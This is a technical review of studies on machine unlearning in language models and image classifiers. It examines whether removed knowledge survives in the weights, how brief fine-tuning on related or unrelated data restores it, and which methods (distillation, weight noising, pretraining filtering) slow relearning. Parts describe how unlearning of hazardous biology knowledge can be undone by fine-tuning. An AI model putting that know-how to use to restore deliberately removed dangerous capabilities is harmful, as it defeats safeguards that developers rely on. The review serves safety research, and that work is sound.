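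Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activity instead of its answers. When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes the activity in a chosen layer towards a random direction. For retain-set text, training keeps the activity close to the original model's. When a question is about forget-set material, the later layers receive a signal that has little to do with the question, so they can fail to produce the answer even if the weights they would use for it haven't changed.

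### What a relearning test measures

Retraining a model on the removed facts proves little, since a model that had never seen them would also learn them eventually. Retraining on some of the facts and testing the model on the others is more informative, as Zheng and colleagues did to study accidental forgetting.

Deliberate unlearning can also fail this kind of test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* cites a result by Deeb and Roger (2024) on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions. Chemistry questions don't teach business, so the weights must still have held much of the knowledge the model seemed to have lost.

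The number of training steps also matters. In BLUR, an earlier benchmark, text on the same topic as the removed material restored the most knowledge. But the relearning sets differed in size, and each model was trained for one pass through its set, so larger sets produced more updates. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* repeated the comparison with an equal number of steps and took the best score reached during relearning, and the advantage of related text largely disappeared. In a test on the Harry Potter books, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

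Filler text can't teach a model anything about Harry Potter, so this too suggests that the knowledge survived unlearning. But the score measured how many words the answers shared with the original model's answers, so some of the gain could come from recovered fluency. Picking the best step also slightly inflates the score for every relearning set, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly due to chance.

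To rule out learning from the new data, researchers need a newcomer that never saw the forget set.

### Names that the model had unlearned

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes an experiment on a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned all of TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers made the model unlearn ten of these authors, then tested whether it could give an author's full name from details such as a place and date of birth.

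The experiment compared two relearning sets. One contained other questions about the authors in the test questions, such as where they were born, and these questions included the authors' names. The other asked for the names of different authors, in much the same words as the test questions. The table shows how often one unlearned model gave the right name.

| Relearning steps | Same authors, other questions | Different authors, name questions | Newcomer, either set |
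|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The model that had never learned the names produced none of them, so the unlearned model must have got them from its own weights. Evidence from relearning is rarely this clear, but the test covers only a handful of authors, so each one has a large effect on the score.

The answers mostly began with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made the words of this phrase much less probable but had a weaker effect on the name itself. In a further experiment, the researchers supplied the opening phrase, and the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any retraining. Unlearning had therefore preserved the link between the question and the name. Relearning mainly had to restore the start of the answer, and training on the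 names of other authors did this just as well.

Most of these experiments used LoRA for unlearning, which leaves the original weights frozen, so it's not surprising that the names survived. But after unlearning with full fine-tuning, answers to name questions about other authors also recovered more than answers to other questions about those authors.

### Whether shared syntax drives recovery

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* concludes that what matters most is syntax, meaning the form of the sentences, and that topic matters less. It measures the similarity of two strings as

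1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one into the other) / (length of the longer string)

The name questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the test questions, while the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23. In the unlearned model, the gradients from the name questions also pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the removed facts. Training on either set would therefore change the weights in similar ways, and such overlap lets retraining on some items restore others.

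However, the two sets differ in more than syntax. The name questions also ask for the same kind of fact and need the same kind of answer, so the type of question could explain the result equally well.

Two more tests suggest that form matters. In the first, the researchers made Llama-2-7b unlearn trivia about Harry Potter. Training it on similar questions about Sherlock Holmes, Frodo Baggins and other characters restored its scores, sometimes to the original level or above. Training it on a text about Harry Potter had little effect, although the text at least partly answered five of the ten test questions. But the text was written in long paragraphs, while the other set consisted of questions and answers, so here too the sets differed in several ways.

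The other test used an ordinary biochemistry passage. Training on text with the same sentence patterns as the passage, but without the answers to the test questions, restored performance almost fully after about 24 steps. Training on text in the format of the test questions restored much less. This makes it less likely that relearning only teaches the model how to take the test.

The reanalysis of BLUR is weaker support for the syntax explanation. Its three Harry Potter sets had similarity scores of 0.189, 0.177 and 0.182, and they restored about equal amounts of the unlearned material. That fits the syntax explanation, but such small differences would also fit many other explanations.

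### Four kinds of forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) followed whole models through unlearning and relearning. They call forgetting catastrophic if performance falls on both the retain set and the forget set, and reversible if relearning restores the forget-set score to about its original level. They don't give exact cut-offs.

| Regime | After unlearning | After relearning |
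|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | only the forget-set score falls | the score returns |
| Reversible, catastrophic | both scores fall | the score returns |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | both scores fall | the score stays low |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | only the forget-set score falls | the score stays low |

The last row is what unlearning is for.

For Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, the forget set was arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. The researchers made either one removal request or a series of up to 100, then briefly fine-tuned the model on the removed data. After a single request, the forget-set score fell, and relearning mostly restored it. With two of the six unlearning methods, for example, it returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally.

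The next table shows the results of gradient ascent after 100 requests. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 20%, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Learning rate and stage | Forget set | Retain set | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 73.1% | 39.6% |
| 3×10⁻⁶, unlearned | 16.8% | 14.4% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
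| 3×10⁻⁶, relearned | 80.8% | 65.2% | 73.4% | 39.9% |
| 5×10⁻⁶, unlearned | 9.1% | 6.2% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| 5×10⁻⁶, relearned | 80.0% | 64.9% | 70.2% | 39.9% |
| 3×10⁻⁵, unlearned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| 3×10⁻⁵, relearned | 2.1% | 1.8% | 19.7% | 0.0% |

The forget-set column is the least informative because the model had just trained on those documents. At the two lower learning rates, it did slightly better on them than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve a model's representations. A simpler explanation is the extra training on the same documents. Comparison with a retrained control would test this.

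The GSM8K column is much better evidence. At a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, the unlearned model solved no problems, but after brief training on abstracts and code, it solved as many as the original model. Such training can't teach a model school mathematics from scratch, so most of the mechanism must have survived unlearning. However, this result covers only abilities that unlearning damaged by accident, and may not hold for the model's knowledge of the removed documents.

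RMU gave a similar pattern. At 3×10⁻⁶, it lowered the forget-set score to 48.9% and the retain-set score to 58.6%, and relearning raised them to 79.8% and 64.6%. At 3×10⁻⁵, the forget-set score fell to 2.3% and recovered only to 45.5%.

### Mathematics in Qwen-2.5-7B

Xu and colleagues also had Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn a collection of mathematics problems. Its GSM8K score started at 80.1%. Six unlearning requests using gradient ascent at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶ reduced it to zero, and relearning raised it to 83.2%. After 100 requests at 5×10⁻⁶, the score was close to zero with all three unlearning methods they tried, and relearning didn't help.

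Scores on MATH, a harder benchmark, are difficult to interpret. NPO was supposed to remove mathematical knowledge, but in the run with six requests at 3×10⁻⁶ it raised the MATH score from 9.0% to 21.5%. Relearning then lowered it to 4.7%. The score presumably depends on something besides knowledge, such as the format of the model's answers.

### How irreversible the losses were

If a model fails to recover, it may have lost the knowledge, or the relearning may have been unsuitable. Xu and colleagues seem to have used the same learning rate for relearning as for unlearning, and relearning at this high rate did further damage. After six NPO unlearning requests at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, Yi-6B still solved 24.7% of the GSM8K problems, but after relearning it solved only 2.0%. Its forget-set score didn't recover either (71.6% before relearning and 71.2% after), although Xu and colleagues give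 this run as an example of reversible forgetting. Relearning at a lower rate might have restored more in the runs that they count as irreversible.

The type of relearning data also made a large difference. The table below shows the forget-set score of a Yi-6B model after relearning. Gradient ascent had reduced the score to zero, with 100 requests at a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁶. Data amounts are relative to the size of the forget set.

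| Amount of data | Removed documents | Retain-set documents | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Retraining on the removed documents restored the score fastest, but enough unrelated data also restored most of it. This test is less strict than the one with invented authors, although it resembles a test on held-out facts. The score presumably measures how often the model correctly predicts the next token of an abstract or a program. A model that has regained its general command of English and code will predict many of those tokens correctly even if it has retained nothing about the document. Scoring a model that was never trained on these documents would show how much of the 65.7% requires memory of them.

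Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge from this model without retraining it, by changing the prompt and by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. The score never rose above 0.03%. Supplying the opening phrase worked for the invented authors because that model could still use the rest of its mechanism, but gradient ascent had damaged this model too badly for a better prompt to help. Relearning could have rebuilt the mechanism in place or repaired one part that everything else depended on, and the scores don't show which.

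In the main experiments, relearning on 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting appeared only when the relearning data left out the removed documents. In that case, the unlearning method was a variant of gradient ascent that updates only the most influential weights.

| Relearning data | Forget set: unlearned, relearned | Retain set: unlearned, relearned |
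|---|---|---|
| Retain-set documents (50%) | 37.8%, 46.9% | 55.9%, 58.3% |
| Unrelated data (100%) | 27.8%, 31.5% | 51.4%, 53.5% |

The retain-set score started at 65.5%, so unlearning lowered it by 10 to 14 percentage points. "Non-catastrophic" is a generous description of that loss on material the model was meant to keep. The first row is also hard to distinguish from reversible forgetting, because the gradient-ascent model in the previous table reached 45.2% with a similar amount of retain-set data and then recovered almost completely when given more. The second row is more convincing, since the same relative amount of unrelated data brought the gradient-ascent model back to 65.7%.

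Membership inference, a common privacy measure, would have been misleading for these models. It uses a model's probabilities to infer which texts were in its training data. In the gradient-ascent run at 3×10⁻⁵, relearning failed and the model scored only 2.1% on the forget set, yet the measure ended above its original value (74.5 compared with 70.8). Xu and colleagues explain that probabilities for the forget set can recover faster than those for the retain set, which makes the two sets easy to separate again even in a useless model.

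### CKA, PCA shift and Fisher information

Xu and colleagues compared the internal activity of the original, unlearned and relearned models on the same texts. One of their measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they put the original model's activity in a table X with one row per input, and the other model's in a table Y. Then

CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / √(Tr(K_X²) × Tr(K_Y²)), where K_X = HXXᵀH

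The matrix H subtracts the average, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. K_X contains the similarity of one model's activity for each pair of inputs, and K_Y contains the same for the other model. CKA is therefore close to 1 if the two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activity varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the main directions before and after training. PCA shift is how far the average activity has moved along the original model's top two directions, and mean PCA distance is the length of this shift averaged over the layers.

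Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. For weight wᵢ, it is roughly

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²]

where E is the average over the test texts. A value near zero means that a small change in the weight would hardly affect the output.

After a single unlearning request, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in nearly every layer. PCA similarity dipped slightly in the early and final layers, but the dips disappeared after relearning. Fisher information changed slightly and then returned to its earlier pattern.

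After 100 requests, the changes were larger. Relearning reversed most of them at the lower learning rates, but at 3×10⁻⁵, CKA and PCA similarity remained low after relearning, and the Fisher values stayed closer to zero than in the original model. The mean PCA distance on the forget set differed between the learning rates in the same way.

| Learning rate | Unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 9.6 | 2.1 |
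| 5×10⁻⁶ | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 133 | 105 |

Xu and colleagues argue that this distance can predict whether a model will recover. In these runs it predicted recovery better than accuracy, which was very low after unlearning whether or not the model later recovered. But the distances aren't comparable across methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.56, and the forget-set score later returned to 77.2%. A run with NPO produced a smaller distance, 1.26, but its score recovered to 43.6%.

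The paper explains the difference between small and large changes with a simplified network. If unlearning adds E₁ and E₂ to the weights of two linear layers, the output matrix changes by

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) − W₂W₁ = E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁

When E₁ and E₂ are ten times as large, the first two terms grow tenfold and the last grows a hundredfold. Xu and colleagues suggest that such interactions between layers build up and make recovery impossible. The algebra explains why activity drifts so much further at high learning rates, but not why training couldn't undo the drift, since subtracting E₁ and E₂ would restore the network exactly, however large they were.

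### The layers where unlearning shows

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, looked for the layers in which an unlearned model starts to differ. They translated TOFU into four more languages and taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B in one language at a time. They then trained each model to say it didn't know the answers to questions about two of TOFU's fictional authors. In the model that learned and unlearned in English, the score on those questions fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100.

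When given the same question, the fine-tuned and unlearned models had closely aligned activity in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly affects how the model turns stored knowledge into an answer. Consistent with this, changing the model's activity while it ran, without retraining it, restored a large share of the answers.

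Their other results fit this account less well. In a PCA, the two models' activity on Chinese questions had clearly separated by layer 10. Unlearning also carried over between languages in a way that late, language-specific changes wouldn't predict. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish could answer only 11% of the questions in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score from 99 to 44. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to disruption of representations that the languages share, which seems inconsistent with their conclusion that unlearning leaves the shared space largely intact. A general tendency to say "I don't know" about the authors in the questions might explain both results, if it takes effect late but in every language.

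Late divergence is also weak evidence of which weights have changed. Small changes in many early layers can add up in the residual stream, as Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, and their combined effect may become visible only near the final layer.

Image classifiers provide more direct evidence about the last layer. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, had a network unlearn 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied each unlearning method to the whole network and, separately, to its last layer alone. The two versions generally had similar internal activity and accuracy, so the methods could have achieved much the same result without changing the earlier layers.

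This may not apply to language models, because they have no output reserved for a particular fact. An image classifier's last layer has a separate set of weights for each class, and a method can make the network stop naming a class by changing those weights.

Kim and colleagues also trained a new network from scratch on the remaining 900 classes. By CKA, every unlearned network resembled the original more than it resembled the new network. They take this as a sign that the methods failed to erase what the original had learned. But an unlearned network starts from the original's weights and the new network starts from random ones, so some of the gap would exist even after perfect unlearning. The similarity between two new networks trained from different starting weights would be a fairer target. Gradient ascent, random labelling and a method called SalUn moved networks far from the original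 but no closer to the new network, so they resembled neither.

### Similar activity can come from different circuits

CKA can equal 1 even when a circuit no longer works. Suppose training rotates a layer's activity in the same way for every input, so that X becomes XR. Since R is a rotation, RRᵀ is the identity matrix and

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Rotating the residual stream activity leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged, so CKA stays at 1. But in GPT-2 small, L9H9 reads names along particular directions in the residual stream. If its weights don't change to match the rotation, it reads the wrong directions and may stop copying names.

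Like comparisons of features, CKA and PCA can miss a mechanism that has moved to other heads. Fisher information has a value for each weight, so it could show that a head's weights have become less important. But Xu and colleagues compare the overall distribution of these values, which could stay the same if another head's weights became more important. Xiang and colleagues warn that similar activity in their own comparisons doesn't guarantee that the model is using the same facts.

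None of these four studies maps a circuit, so they give evidence that knowledge survived but don't identify the components that retrieve it. The invented authors in TOFU would suit a circuit-mapping study. Researchers could look for the circuit that produces an author's name in four models: the original, the unlearned model, one that has relearned from other authors' names, and a retrained control.

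Faithfulness scores are unreliable in a model that has lost the behaviour. Researchers could avoid this problem by supplying the opening phrase of the answer, because the unlearned model then still usually gives the right name. If the original circuit produces the name then, unlearning preserved it. If the circuit also produces the name after relearning, when the model writes the whole answer itself, relearning has brought the old circuit back into use.

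## Which kinds of removal slow relearning down

If relearning is fast because much of the old mechanism is still in the weights, removing more of that mechanism should slow relearning down. Researchers have tried editing the components that look up a fact, training a fresh or partly randomised model to copy the unlearned one, pushing the weights far from their original values, and keeping the material out of pretraining. Most of them wanted to make models harder to tamper with, but their results also test this explanation.

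### The never-trained yardstick

A model that never saw the removed material can also learn it eventually, so the fairest target is for the unlearned model to relearn it no faster than that model learns it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test for image classifiers. The unlearned model and a model retrained from scratch without the forget set receive the same further training. The unlearned model passes if it scores no higher than the retrained one on the forget-set images left out of that training.

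A model that was never trained on the removed data can still get some answers right. One forget set contained 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes, and a classifier trained without them recognised about half of them because it had learned from photographs of other aeroplanes. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model without some of the invented authors in TOFU. The probabilities it gave to the missing answers varied widely, so a method that pushes them all towards zero lowers some of them too much.

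If an unlearned model relearns more slowly than the never-trained model, the method has probably done more than remove knowledge, since missing knowledge alone should only slow relearning to the never-trained model's speed.

### Same answers, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model whose answers were already perfect would pass this test. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then distilled the English-only model (the teacher) into the bilingual model (the student), training the student to match the teacher's output probabilities in both languages. A second student started from random weights and learned from the same teacher.

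By the end, both students gave nearly the same outputs as the teacher. But when the researchers trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student learned much faster than the fresh student and the teacher, which learned at about the same speed. The same pattern held when the removed skill was multiplication and division, and at every learning rate they tried.

Because the two students differed only in their starting weights, this is strong evidence that the head start comes from the weights and that a model's answers can't reveal it. But the experiment doesn't show which weights mattered. For example, the bilingual model had also learned useful embeddings for Korean text, which could speed up relearning even if the circuits that predicted Korean words no longer worked.

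In practice, developers don't have a perfect teacher, so the researchers also used models unlearned by three standard methods as teachers. Fresh students relearned much more slowly than these teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a never-trained model. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the student was limited by a less selective teacher. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best teacher.

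A freshly initialized student model has none of the original model's components. If it later learns to multiply, it must have built the mechanism during that training, though it could still end up using the same method.

### Partly randomised copies

Training a fresh student takes a lot of compute, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It changes the unlearned weights θ to

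(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. The unlearned model then teaches the damaged copy until the copy has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retained tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The more of the old weights UNDO discarded, the more slowly the model relearned. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to α and was already noticeably higher at 0.2. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. One possible reason is that multiplication shares components with addition, which distillation has to restore. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the model as resistant as one never trained on the removed skill, using 60 to 80% of the compute needed to train such a model.

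The strength of the noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. The two-part model from the discussion of relearning speed suggests why. After removal, its gain g was zero and its upstream signal c was 1.94, so g² + c² was 3.75. Shrinking both parts with α = 0.6 reduces c to 0.78 and g² + c² to 0.60, so relearning starts about a sixth as fast. The head start stays small unless the repair strengthens the upstream signal again.

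We'd expect this gradual effect if the old weights are the source of fast relearning. The evidence from a larger pretrained model is less clear. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but scores on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, were 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They compared UNDO only with other unlearning methods, so the test doesn't show how close the result came to a model never trained on the hazardous knowledge.

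### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict relearning. They made ResNet-18, a small image classifier, unlearn 500 atypical images at a time. They chose atypical images because a model already recognises typical ones without having been trained on them, which leaves little to relearn.

After unlearning, many models recognised about half of the removed aeroplanes, like a model that had never been trained on them. Further training on the retain set alone raised several of the unlearned models to nearly 100%, while the never-trained model stayed at about half. The retained images therefore couldn't have taught the classifiers to recognise the removed ones, so the information must have survived unlearning. Recovery was somewhat weaker with new images than with the retained training images, which fits the idea that retraining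 on old items pulls shared weights back towards their earlier values.

The researchers then measured how far each method had moved the weights, using L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two models' weights). Methods that moved the weights further generally made models more resistant to relearning.

Their other measure was linear mode connectivity. It follows the straight line between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ,

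θ(a) = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθᵤ

and checks whether accuracy collapses as a goes from 0 to 1. Accuracy did collapse between the original and the never-trained model, although both had started from the same random weights. It didn't collapse for SCRUB, one of the easily reversed methods.

To test these predictors, the researchers built methods that changed them on purpose.

| Method | What it does | Resistance to relearning |
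|---|---|---|
| Weight Distortion | adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set | high |
| Weight Dist Reg | rewards distance from the original weights while training on the retain set | high |
| CBFT | makes models halfway along the line perform badly | lower than the other two |

CBFT created a larger barrier, as intended, but the model's weights stayed fairly close to the original ones. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance from the original weights predicts slow relearning more reliably than the barrier does.

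Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. If someone swapped all the weights of L9H9 in GPT-2 small with those of another head in the same layer, the model would compute exactly what it did before and relearn at the same speed, even though its weights would be some distance from the original's. The straight line between the two sets of weights may also pass through models that work badly. Distance probably predicts resistance in these experiments because noise and distance penalties scramble whatever the retain set doesn't protect. That would also fit the free-lunch result, in which distance alone makes no difference.

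The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as a basic tension between resistance and usefulness, but some of the resistance may have come from general damage to the model.

### Editing where a model looks up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tried a more targeted way to remove a mechanism than scrambling the weights. They tested it on facts about which sport an athlete plays. They built on an account of factual recall in which early MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the representation of the athlete's name, and later attention heads and MLPs extract it and turn it into an answer.

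The researchers found the lookup layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by training probes to read the sport from each layer. In Gemma-7B, probe accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7. For comparison, they used two automated methods, causal tracing and attribution patching, which choose components by their effect on the final answer and tended to select later layers. Each selection contained the same number of trainable parameters.

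In one experiment, the researchers made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport when completing a sentence and when choosing between four sports.

| Components trained | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
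| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching produced a model that never completed the sentence correctly but still chose the right sport three-quarters of the time, so the model had evidently kept the facts. The 11% score after lookup editing is harder to interpret. Guessing would give 25%, which suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid the answer "basketball".

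For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues made separate edits that gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the removed facts after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits.

We'd expect this if the edits based on effects on the answer disable the extraction step and leave the lookup intact. The probe results support this explanation. The probes still decoded the true sport from early layers almost perfectly after those edits, but more often decoded the false one after lookup edits.

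But other comparisons weaken the case for targeting the lookup layers. Training the whole model, all the MLPs or a random selection of components gave resistance to relearning that the paper calls competitive. The evidence that edits to the extraction step are easy to reverse is therefore stronger than the evidence that lookup edits are unusually hard to reverse.

This study also has no comparison model that was never trained on the athletes' true sports. Random guessing among the three sports would get about a third right, so 20% is below chance. The false facts were probably still interfering with recall of the true ones. A model trained on the same false sports, but never on the true ones, would be a better baseline than chance.

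The other tasks didn't distinguish between the methods. When the edit changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half of the players fully restored the original answer for the rest, whichever components had been edited, because the model could learn to answer "basketball" again. On CounterFact, a collection of more varied facts, no edited model recovered more than 7%.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

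O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, worked at a much larger scale with models that had never been trained on the filtered material. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones didn't get less training overall. The strong filter removed any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, or about 8% of the pretraining documents.

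They compared these with models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking. This method trains small additions to the weights so that the model's internal activity on unwanted text is perpendicular to what it was before. Despite its name, it doesn't target a mapped circuit.

The most informative test was further training on WikiText, which consists of general encyclopedia articles. The models treated with circuit breaking quickly regained their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models didn't improve. General articles should teach a model little specialised biology, so the circuit-breaking models must have kept much of what they had learned.

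The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times the resistance of the methods applied after pretraining. The filtered models had little to relearn, so the result shows how slowly a model of this size learns such material for the first time, not how well it resists relearning. An unlearned model would have to relearn the material just as slowly to match them.

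General damage probably doesn't explain this. The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They could also answer biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Filtering had therefore removed facts but left the mechanisms for reading and using them, so a filtered model that later learned the facts could use those mechanisms.

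Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate how much a model has relearned. On the original biology benchmark, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options together. In a separate experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

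### Slow relearning without erasure

Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than fast relearning is that it survived. When Xu and colleagues unlearned at a high learning rate, Yi-6B failed to relearn the removed documents, but it also lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Those studies also found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly.

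*Erase or Hide?* (2025) adds a penalty to unlearning and varies its weight, showing how a method's strength can affect both resistance to relearning and the model's other knowledge. At a weight of 0.0001, the unlearned model was highly vulnerable to two attacks that tested whether the removed knowledge would return. At 0.001 it was less vulnerable, with no reported loss of other knowledge. At 0.01 its accuracy on unseen retained facts began to fall, and at 1.0 so did its accuracy on the facts it had trained on. Some resistance is therefore possible without measurable damage, though testing only the strongest setting couldn't have shown this.

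A model can also relearn slowly because its weights are a bad starting point for training. Take a simple loss that curves κ times as steeply in one direction as in another. The ratio κ is called the condition number. The steep direction limits how large each step can be, so the error in the shallow direction shrinks by a factor of only

1 − 1/κ

per step. With κ = 10, halving the error takes about 7 steps. With κ = 1,000, it takes about 693. The answer is equally far away in both cases, but one model needs 100 times as much training to reach it.

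*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to slow relearning partly in this way. Its method repeatedly mixes random weights into the model to try to raise the condition number of the model's weights to the higher level typical before training. The random weights also overwrite part of the old mechanism, so we can't tell from a slow relearning curve which effect was responsible.

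An unsuitable learning rate during relearning can also make a model look resistant, and this may have happened in some of Xu and colleagues' runs. The table compares the studies on these points.

| Study | Never-trained comparison | Retained ability | Learning rates in relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | none | similar MMLU scores across methods | one setup |
| Lee, Foote and colleagues, small models | yes | mostly within 5% of the teacher for UNDO | several, with the fastest relearning reported |
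| Lee, Foote and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | none | MMLU 4.88% lower | several |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | yes | lowest for the most resistant methods | one in the main experiments |
| O'Brien and colleagues | the filtered models themselves | no loss found | one |

The distillation experiments on small models come closest to ruling out the alternatives, but a test on new material would still help. Researchers could train the UNDO model, the ordinary unlearned model and the never-trained model on a third language that none of them had seen. If the UNDO model learned this language as fast as the others and was slow only on Korean, it would have lost its head start in Korean. If it was slow on both languages, the cause would more likely be damage or a harder optimisation problem.
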